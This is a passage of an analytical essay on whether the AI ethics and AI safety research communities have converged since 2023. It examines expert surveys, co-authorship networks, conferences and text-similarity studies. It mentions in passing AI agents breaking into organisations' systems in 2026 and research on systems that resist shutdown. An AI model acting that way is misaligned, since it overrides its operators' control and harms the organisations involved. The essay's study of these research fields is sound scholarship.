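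A second result suggests that rankings depend as much on the question asked as on the experts chosen. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' greatest concerns but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues think this may be because experts judged risks outside their own expertise, or cared about things the severity scale did not capture. A funder who used the first list would spend much more on reducing this risk than one who used the second.

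The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. AI researchers more broadly seem to hold similar views. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

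This is some evidence of shared priorities, because both communities have reasons to want outside limits on AI companies, but it doesn't show whether they want the same limits. A safety researcher and an AI ethics researcher could both describe the company as "primarily responsible", yet the first might want a regulator to stop the release of a dangerous model, while the second might want the regulator to give rejected job applicants a right of appeal.

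### Surveys that separate the communities

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, came closer to comparing the two communities. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They classed the survey participants as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative (10) researchers, because some disciplines fit neither "ethics" nor "safety".

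Bo and colleagues asked about methods rather than dangers. Researchers from all four groups valued studies of people for understanding how AI causes harm, though technical researchers tended to value them less and collaborated less across disciplines. Yet many of the technical researchers interviewed criticised their own field's habit of reducing complicated harms to a single score, a complaint AI ethics researchers have made for years. People who attend a conference that combines the two fields are probably more open to each other's work than most, so the differences may be larger elsewhere.

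As reported, none of these surveys follows AI ethics and AI safety researchers separately over time. AI Impacts has repeated its poll since 2016, but it recruits from AI research in general. Bo and colleagues distinguished researchers by discipline, but only once. The surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Saeri and colleagues also ended before AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. Those incidents may have changed what researchers in both communities worry about.

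The surveys therefore show overlap among AI experts in general, many of whom take social harms and catastrophic risks seriously and want companies and governments to deal with both. They can't show that the two communities' priorities have moved closer since 2023. If AI ethics researchers had given loss of control 5% of an imaginary budget in 2023 and gave it 20% today, the average for all AI researchers might hardly change.

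## Who publishes and meets with whom

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University measured the distance between AI ethics and AI safety by looking at which researchers write papers together. They released their study in December 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference that tries to bring the two fields together. Their main figure suggests a deep divide, but some of their other figures show a good deal of mixing.

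### How the study sorted papers and people

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language technology. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance".

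Roytburg and Miller's search found 11,831 papers with at least one search term, according to the appendix to their preprint. A language model was then used to filter out papers that weren't about AI ethics or AI safety, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. A paper with only safety terms scores 1, and one with only ethics terms scores 0. Authors get scores the same way, based on all their papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded anyone with a single paper from the author network, leaving 4,564 people.

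| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

These groups don't quite match the communities that argued in 2023. Only about a fifth of the papers come from FAccT and AIES, while a third come from conferences on language technology. The study may count someone who builds hate speech filters as an ethics researcher, and someone who makes models more reliable on unfamiliar data as a safety researcher, even if neither took any interest in the dispute. It also leaves out the safety research that appears only on company websites and forums.

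### Who writes with whom

In the author network, where a tie joins two people who have written a paper together, 83.1% of ties were between members of the same group. This share is called homophily. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and 68.2% of the ties involving an ethics author were with another ethics author.

The overall figure is higher than either group's because a tie between the groups counts in both groups' shares but only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller don't show this sum, but for every 100 ties between the groups, their percentages work out to about 277 ties among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. That makes 491 ties within a group out of 591, or 83.1%.

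The sum works only if every author in the network is classed as either safety or ethics. But under the labels in the table, an author with only safety terms can never have written with an author with only ethics terms, because the terms in their joint paper would count towards both authors' scores. Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser rule for the network, perhaps placing each mixed author on the side with more matching terms, but they don't explain it. They describe the 83.1% as ties between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which doesn't fit their own labels.

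They report that the result is statistically significant, but not what homophily would be if people ignored field when choosing co-authors. The head counts allow a rough estimate. The network has 1,233 authors with only safety terms and 1,003 with only ethics terms, or 55.1% and 44.9% of the combined total. If these authors paired up at random, 30.4% of pairs would be two safety authors and 20.1% would be two ethics authors, so homophily would be about 50.5%. A looser rule for classifying authors would change the head counts, but even a 60–40 split would give only 52%. Ties between the fields are therefore about a third as common as they would be under random pairing.

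Random pairing is too low a baseline, however, because the same papers determine both the ties and the labels. Suppose two researchers write one ethics paper together, and each writes two more with other people, choosing ethics or safety for each paper by coin toss. Each researcher is labelled ethics unless both tosses come up safety, a one-in-four chance. The two therefore get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither chooses colleagues by field. If they write two of their three papers together, both about ethics, they always get the same label.

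Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors, which can't correct for the overlap between ties and labels because a shuffled label is no longer based on the person's papers. A fairer test would shuffle topics among the papers and then relabel the authors. The gap between 50.5% and 83.1% is so large that some of it probably reflects real separation, but research groups publish together repeatedly, so the overlap could account for a good part of it.

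### Large gaps and small ones

The study's other comparisons show much smaller differences. The first chance figure in this table comes from the head counts, and Roytburg and Miller obtained the others by shuffling the labels.

| Measure | Actual network | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between authors on the same side | 83.1% | About 50.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
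| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A path is a chain of co-authors. If a safety researcher has written with someone who has written with an ethics researcher, the safety and ethics researchers are two steps apart. Of the shortest paths between the fields, 58.0% pass through at least one of the roughly 46 people with the most co-authors, who make up the top 1%. Roytburg and Miller correctly conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, but the dependence is nearly as strong when researchers are assigned to the two fields at random, because people with many co-authors lie on most of the paths between any two groups. The abstract also attributes the bridging to 5% of "papers", although the published table counts authors.

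Roytburg and Miller argue that these connections are also fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both of their randomised networks. The change in homophily is better evidence. It rose to 85.8% without those 100 people and to 90.7% without the top 400, which suggests that the best-connected authors write across the divide more than others.

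The five-step result shows a modest separation. If the field labels were shuffled, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would be linked within five steps, about a quarter more than the actual 16.9%. But the preprint's appendix reports that only 15.0% of pairs within AI ethics were linked that closely, compared with 23.6% within AI safety. A typical ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. Part of the distance between the fields probably exists because AI ethics consists of many small groups that don't write with one another. Within seven steps, 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs were linked, only one percentage point below the average within the two fields.

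### People with a record in both fields

Among authors with at least two papers, 51% have published in both ethics and safety, which is the most important evidence against two closed camps. These authors link the fields even where their co-authors work in only one. Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Of the links involving a safety paper, more than half led to an ethics paper and only 46.5% to another safety paper.

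But 51% is lower than chance would produce. If every author had drawn two papers at random from the collection, about 59% of authors would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with three or more papers. Researchers do specialise, but much less than the 83.1% figure suggests.

Authors can also be labeled mixed on little evidence. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency". An AI ethics researcher who mentions one of these safety terms once, in one abstract, could be labeled mixed without having met a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller found that their keywords had a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They used the language model to discard irrelevant papers and asked it to name each paper's field, but they still based the labels on the keywords. Using the model's answers would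 probably have separated the fields more cleanly.

The study can't show whether the divide narrowed after 2023, because it treats all six years as one period. About a third of the papers came out before 2023. If about a third of the ties also date from before 2023, an average of 83% could mean that homophily fell from 90% to 80% or rose from 77% to 86%. Roytburg and Miller have published their data and code, so other researchers could calculate homophily for each year. The 2025 figure would need to be treated with care, because that year's papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available.

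### The Stanford workshop

Counting co-authors misses people who meet and argue but write separate papers. The Stanford workshop of November 2023 was an early attempt to arrange such meetings. Valenzuela and Harding name 13 presenters from universities, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. They describe the talks one at a time, each followed by a discussion, and mention no parallel sessions, so people from both fields apparently heard the same arguments.

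Some of those arguments were about whether AI companies should do this work at all. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a method that uses in-person focus groups to write rules for a chatbot. They had recruited participants from four groups marginalised in the United States, and the resulting rules differed from those that developers had written. Audience members questioned whether an exercise run by a leading AI developer could be legitimate, and whether advocacy groups ought to take part. The speakers shared some of these doubts.

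Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face presented a way to evaluate the social impact of AI, including its effects on inequality, labour and the environment. Asked how such evaluations could have "teeth", Solaiman said this depended on the subject, and that a finding about terrorism was more likely to have an effect.

The workshop's announcement promised to gather leading practitioners of the sociotechnical approach, so many of the guests already accepted the idea they had come to discuss. The guests were therefore not a cross-section of the two fields. None of the talks that Valenzuela and Harding summarise was mainly about keeping control of a highly capable system, although Hadfield-Menell's, on a theorem about badly chosen targets, came close. Lazar was already involved in AI ethics as a member of FAccT's executive committee.

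The workshop's results are hard to trace. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, an account by one of the hosts, reports that Lazar and other participants were already planning more events. *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a session on the subject that Andrew Smart and colleagues led for an AI ethics audience at FAccT in 2024. The lab received $480,000 for sociotechnical AI safety from Survival and Flourishing, which funds work on humanity's long-term survival. Money from the safety side is thus paying for an approach that many AI ethics researchers favour, but the lab doesn't attribute the grant to the workshop.

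Nathan Lambert spoke at the Stanford workshop about the weaknesses of training models on human preferences. He later co-wrote the research agenda with Curtis and colleagues, but that agenda grew mostly out of the Berkeley workshop. Much of the work discussed at Stanford predated the workshop, including the public constitution that Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented. The Stanford workshop may have strengthened relationships more than it started them.

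### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to make such meetings permanent. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, a steering committee chaired by Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa, all Nobel laureates, among the speakers.

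The main speakers came from both sides of the 2023 dispute. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, names ten, including Margaret Mitchell, who had said that ignoring active harms was a privilege, and Max Tegmark, the president of the institute that wrote the pause letter. Mitchell spoke about developing ethical AI and Tegmark about limits to prevent existential threats. The list also includes Kate Crawford, who studies the social and environmental harms of AI, but none of Mitchell's three listed co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots".

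The conference combined plenary sessions with separate tracks. ICT4Peace mentions tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and the control of real systems. Most of these are standard AI safety subjects, and none is named after fairness or discrimination. An AI ethics researcher could hear Tegmark at a plenary and then spend the rest of the day with people whose interests were closer to their own.

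Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes participation as free but by invitation, with applicants required to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster. The audience was therefore partly self-selected. CDAC Network puts attendance in the thousands, which may include people who watched the livestream.

The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. Such a call is a step towards shared priorities, but an association can issue one without asking each speaker to endorse it.

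The second conference, at UNESCO in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. It too had separate workshops. One, AIMII, dealt with manipulation and the integrity of information. The German institute DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes another, in which researchers from DFKI and the universities of Freiburg and Oxford asked what makes human oversight of AI effective. The subject suited a mixed audience, since both fields study it.

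The proceedings IASEAI published in July contain 58 items. One paper proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind contributed to a paper on whether advanced models can act stealthily. Both fields appear in the volume, but that takes less cooperation than writing a paper together, because neither team has to persuade the other of anything.

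The association's committees demand closer collaboration because their members have to make decisions together. CDAC Network reports that the association has more than 2,000 members and a council that develops its policies. Mitchell sits on the council's community committee with Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face. Roytburg and Miller cite a 2023 talk by Luccioni as an example of how explicit the divide had become. People from AI ethics have therefore done more than speak as guests at an event led by safety researchers, though membership of one committee doesn't show how much influence they have over the association as a whole.

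Some established conferences have hosted similar meetings. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) describes a workshop whose aims included dialogue between AI safety and AI ethics. According to SoLaR's *List of accepted papers*, the invited speakers spoke one after another in shared sessions, with talks on interpretability and model robustness in the morning and on culture and law in the afternoon. Maarten Sap, one of the workshop's organisers, later co-wrote a paper on privacy, published in the IASEAI proceedings.

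Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. This could help people who want to work across safety and ethics but fear that reviewers in their own field won't value the result. The requirement might not bring the two fields together, though, because a computer scientist who works on fairness could satisfy it by writing with a sociologist from FAccT.

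## How often papers in each field engage with the other

In a study published in March 2026 and revised that October, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They studied the texts because researchers can co-author papers or sit on committees with people from the other field without discussing its ideas in print. By their count, 95.4% of the papers hardly dealt with the other field. But the study also shows that the two fields work on many of the same problems, and that their texts have grown more alike.

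### Two scores and four modes

The ethics papers come from FAccT and AIES. Safety has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with work by individual researchers and by 35 laboratories and research groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the British AI Security Institute. The two collections are about the same size.

A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A score of 1 means they never address the other field, 2 means they mention it in passing, 3 means it is a major theme and 4 means it is the main topic. Integration is how far the authors combine the two fields' concerns. A score of 1 means they stay within one field's way of thinking, 2 means they use ideas from both without connecting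 them, 3 means they argue that the concerns are connected and 4 means they build a joint approach.

Working on a topic associated with the other field doesn't count as engagement. A fairness paper on how companies train models on human feedback gets 1 for engagement unless it also discusses what safety researchers think.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes.

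| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

One of their examples of disengagement is a FAccT paper on rankings by Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, who call a ranking fair if a fair draw from the candidates could plausibly have produced it. Suppose 20 equally qualified people apply for a job, ten of them women, and the top five are all men. A random draw would give that result only 1.6% of the time, so the ranking looks unfair. The method is useful and doesn't require taking a position on loss of control.

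The public constitution for Claude is an example of compartmentalized coexistence. Huang and colleagues' paper scores high on integration because it combines public deliberation with a method of training models to follow written principles, but low on engagement because it hardly discusses AI safety's main concerns. The name of this mode is a little misleading because it suggests that authors keep two sets of concerns apart. Authors must connect those concerns to score at least 3 for integration, which this mode requires, but they leave out the other field's arguments.

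### What disengagement means

Seventy-five percent of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers, about two thirds of the whole collection, contain no mention of the other field. At least another quarter of the papers mention it but still count as disengaged. For example, a safety researcher might list bias among the harms of language models in an introduction and then move on. Between two thirds and 95% of the papers are therefore disengaged, depending on how much discussion of the other field one expects.

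It would help to know how often researchers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other. Few papers on heart disease discuss cancer research as a field, but that doesn't mean cardiologists and oncologists are in conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the papers that don't engage with the other field as mostly narrow technical or empirical work. Their safety collection includes a paper by Zhu, Kang and Chen on how robots can safely handle objects they have to touch. Zhu, Kang and Chen had no obvious reason to discuss discrimination, and leaving it out is no sign of hostility to people who study it.

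Shared words can also suggest a connection where none exists. When Mircea and colleagues write about "alignment", they mean that the signals used to adjust a model during training point in the same direction. Such differences in meaning can mislead any study that relies on keywords, including Roytburg and Miller's analysis of co-authors.

The medical comparison is limited because cardiologists and oncologists, unlike AI ethics and AI safety researchers, rarely give a minister competing advice about the same law. Disengagement matters more when two researchers study the same problem and ignore each other's work on it. A fairer measure would be the share of papers on a common subject, such as how to audit an AI system, that discuss the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their categories for each paper, so someone could attempt this.

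### How far to trust the labels

Human annotators checked 272 papers, including 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. Their agreement with the language model was modest at first, at 0.48 for one score and 0.38 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the annotators saw the model's reasons. They may have noticed passages they had overlooked, or they may just have been persuaded, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

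The counts of 72, 59 and 32 are rough because a difference of one point can move a paper to another mode. If an annotator gives a paper 3 for engagement and the model gives it 2, the paper counts as a bridge under the annotator's score but as coexistence under the model's.

They could also be too low. If 2% of the 3,392 disengaged papers belonged in another mode, that would be 68 papers, more than the entire bridging group, yet a random check of 100 disengaged papers would have a 13% chance of finding none of them. The main result would change little, since 93.5% of the papers would still be disengaged.

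### Who confronts whom

Confrontation is rare in both fields but more common in ethics, where it appears in 1.48% of papers (about 26), compared with 0.34% (about 6) in safety. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it fits Häggström's impression that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote several confrontational papers without naming them, but one of the quotations comes from a well-known FAccT paper, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. In it, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that many AI products don't work. They studied 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, and opened with a Michigan system that had wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. They reasoned that a machine has to work before it can work too well, and called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature".

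The remark about loss of control takes up one paragraph of a 22-page paper. In the same section, Raji and colleagues criticise fairness researchers for a similar mistake, assuming that a biased model would be accurate if nobody had to make it fair. They were criticising anyone in either field who took the industry's claims for granted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that confrontation is usually a secondary thread in the papers where it occurs, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring rule that requires a "major thread".

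Writing a confrontational paper doesn't make someone a permanent opponent of AI safety. Deborah Raji, the paper's first author, later helped write the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Only part of the paper's argument has weakened since it was published. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to call concern about loss of control premature, but they don't show that software for detecting benefit fraud works.

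The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote are milder. One rejects giving machines full moral reasoning and calls for machines that are stable and safe. Another disputes the claim that language models can't have beliefs. Neither attacks research into discrimination or labour, so even the figure of six may exaggerate how often safety researchers oppose AI ethics in formal papers. But the study may miss much of what they write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they would be more likely to express annoyance with AI ethics.

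Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of the dispute in these papers is about how capable AI can become rather than moral values. Häggström had also put a question of fact near the centre of the conflict, as had Bristow and colleagues. This is mildly encouraging, since new evidence is more likely to change people's forecasts than their values.

### What the bridging papers are about

Some researchers were trying to bridge the fields well before 2023. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to sorting researchers into people who care about AI's near-term problems and people who care about its long-term ones. They replaced this single distinction with four:

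- whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones;
- whether to concentrate on well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- whether to give priority to the most extreme outcomes.

A researcher can combine these choices in many ways. For example, someone might study how the software that employers use today could entrench inequality for generations. The system is current but the effect is distant, so "near-term" and "long-term" are both poor labels for the work. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such questions because neither camp would consider them its own.

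Prunkl and Whittlestone also described a debate in which people talked past each other. Oren Etzioni had argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings of extinction by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when such AI would arrive. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now. Their distinctions make such disagreements easier to identify but can't resolve them.

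In 2021, Stix and Maas suggested that the two sides cooperate on selected policies that both wanted, each for its own reasons. The 2025 open letter about the EU's code of practice came close to this, because groups worried about human rights and groups worried about advanced AI asked for the same rule.

A third example, by Varshney in 2024, is more typical of the bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. Varshney argues that a language model's values should come from the communities that will use it, not from a supposedly universal list. Most authors in this group similarly treat alignment as a question of values and power, and want safety to include social harms. They connect the two fields, but expect safety researchers to make most of the changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making loan decisions fair, would probably see this as another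 attempt to widen the term "safety".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to record which risks and remedies were central to each of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. The table shows some of the results.

| Central subject | Coexistence | Confrontation | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety measures | 67% | 47% | 59% |
| Tests and benchmarks for safety | 67% | 34% | 49% |
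| Bias and discrimination | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Catastrophic and existential risk | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Misleading claims about AI | 6% | 31% | 10% |
| Exploitation of workers | None | 16% | 2% |

The bridging papers rarely deal with the subjects that caused the most anger in 2023. Catastrophic risk was central to about nine of the 59, and the exploitation of workers to only one. The papers more often connect the fields through technical safeguards, testing or bias, which may be easier places to start, but they contain little about how to weigh extinction against the treatment of data labelers. The groups are small, so one or two papers can change a percentage noticeably, but the low figure for catastrophic risk is striking in papers meant to connect AI ethics with AI safety.

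### Where the subjects overlap

The two fields have more in common in what they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up detailed lists of the risks and remedies in each field. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories from each list.

The table pairs similar categories from the two lists. The wording often differs between the fields, so small differences in the numbers mean little.

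| Subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor explanations of what a model does | 152 | 132 |
| Unreliable benchmarks | 46 | 123 |
| Audits (for safety, also risk assessments) | 153 | 150 |
| Finding out what people value or prefer | 114 | 122 |
| Resisting deliberate attacks | 28 | 131 |
| Coping with unfamiliar data | 13 | 217 |

The first four rows are common ground. Researchers in both fields want to know what goes on inside a model, whether its test scores mean anything, who checks the company's work and what people want from the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider the work on human values perhaps the most striking overlap among the remedies. Ethics researchers have developed ways to ask different groups of people what they value. Safety researchers have tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour, or from their choices between two answers. A company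 that trains a chatbot needs both kinds of work, because a good method of learning from ratings is of limited use if the ratings come from the wrong people.

Researchers in the two fields often study these subjects for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly study governance to establish who is liable when a system causes harm, while safety researchers more often want to keep systems reliable throughout their life. Ethics researchers who ask where training data came from are usually interested in consent, copyright or abusive content. Safety researchers ask what the model learned to do from the data, or how much of the data it memorised.

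The fields overlap least on technical robustness (the last two rows), which is a system's ability to keep working when someone attacks it or conditions change. Safety researchers study it more than almost anything else, and few ethics researchers do. But 78 ethics papers examine whether a fair model stays fair when the data change, which is also a question about robustness. If a bank develops a lending model in one city and uses it in another, the same tests could help a safety researcher check whether it still predicts who will repay and an ethics researcher check whether its errors now fall mainly on one group.

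Some methods are rarely used in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 290 ethics papers on involving affected communities in design, while the nearest safety category, asking stakeholders what a system should do, has 29. Another 22 safety papers are about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method the study did not find in AI ethics.

Little of the safety collection is about the dangers that dominated the news in 2023. Its largest category of risk, with 282 papers, is poor choices in designing a model, while 34 papers are about systems that resist being shut down and 21 are about the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the ethics collection, by contrast, 843 papers, nearly half the total, are about bias in automated decisions. The papers match the stereotype of AI ethics as mainly a field about bias fairly well, but they don't match the stereotype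 of AI safety as mainly a field about extinction.

### Are the texts growing more alike?

The March version of the study included the most direct evidence that the fields have moved closer over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each paper into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and depends on the angle between two arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

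A simplified example describes each paper with two numbers, one for how much it is about fairness and one for how much it is about attacks on models. An ethics paper that scores 4 and 1 and a safety paper that scores 1 and 4 have a cosine similarity of 0.47. A later safety paper that discusses fairness more, and scores 3 and 4, has a similarity of 0.78 to the ethics paper. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, most of which have no meaning that a person could name.

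Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared every ethics paper with every safety paper from the same year and found that the average similarity had risen. They also compared each field's papers with the average paper in the other field. Safety papers had moved towards the average ethics paper, but ethics papers had not moved towards the average safety paper in the same way. The October version keeps this result, though in an appendix.

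They caution, for both versions, that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike. This could explain some of the recent increase. It explains the direction less convincingly, since both fields have access to the tools and ethics papers should have moved towards safety as well, unless safety researchers used the tools much more. One could test this by checking whether papers within each field have also grown more alike, or whether the trend began before ChatGPT came out.

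Even if the convergence is real, it may have other causes. Many older safety papers were about game-playing agents and image classifiers, while newer ones are more often about chatbots. A safety paper about chatbots may resemble an ethics paper because both are about language and users, even if its author has no interest in justice. Research groups that work on policy may also be writing a larger share of recent safety papers, which would shift the average even if no individual researcher changed direction.

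The measure also can't distinguish a change of concerns from a change of vocabulary. Safety papers would move towards ethics papers whether safety researchers had become sincerely interested in social harms or, as some critics suspect, had adopted only the language of AI ethics. Finding out which happened would require reading a sample of the papers from each year.

### Work that fits neither collection

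Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume that every paper belongs to either ethics or safety, which they call a practical simplification. They leave out a "sociotechnical AI safety" category because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how the work differs from existing safety research, though they agree that it is a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

The simplification can affect a paper's mode. Most of the people who worked on the public constitution were at Anthropic, one of the laboratories whose work makes up the safety collection. But the paper appeared at FAccT, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated it as an ethics paper and asked how much it engaged with safety. If they had treated it as a safety paper, they would have asked how much it engaged with AI ethics, and the answer might well have been different. Huang and colleagues start from the premise that developers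 should not decide alone how a model behaves, as many AI ethics researchers have also argued.

Google DeepMind's three-layer framework would raise the same difficulty, because it came from a company known for safety research but covers the concerns of both fields. People who think the divide is closing are often thinking of such work, but they can't learn from the study how much of it exists or whether it has grown since 2023.
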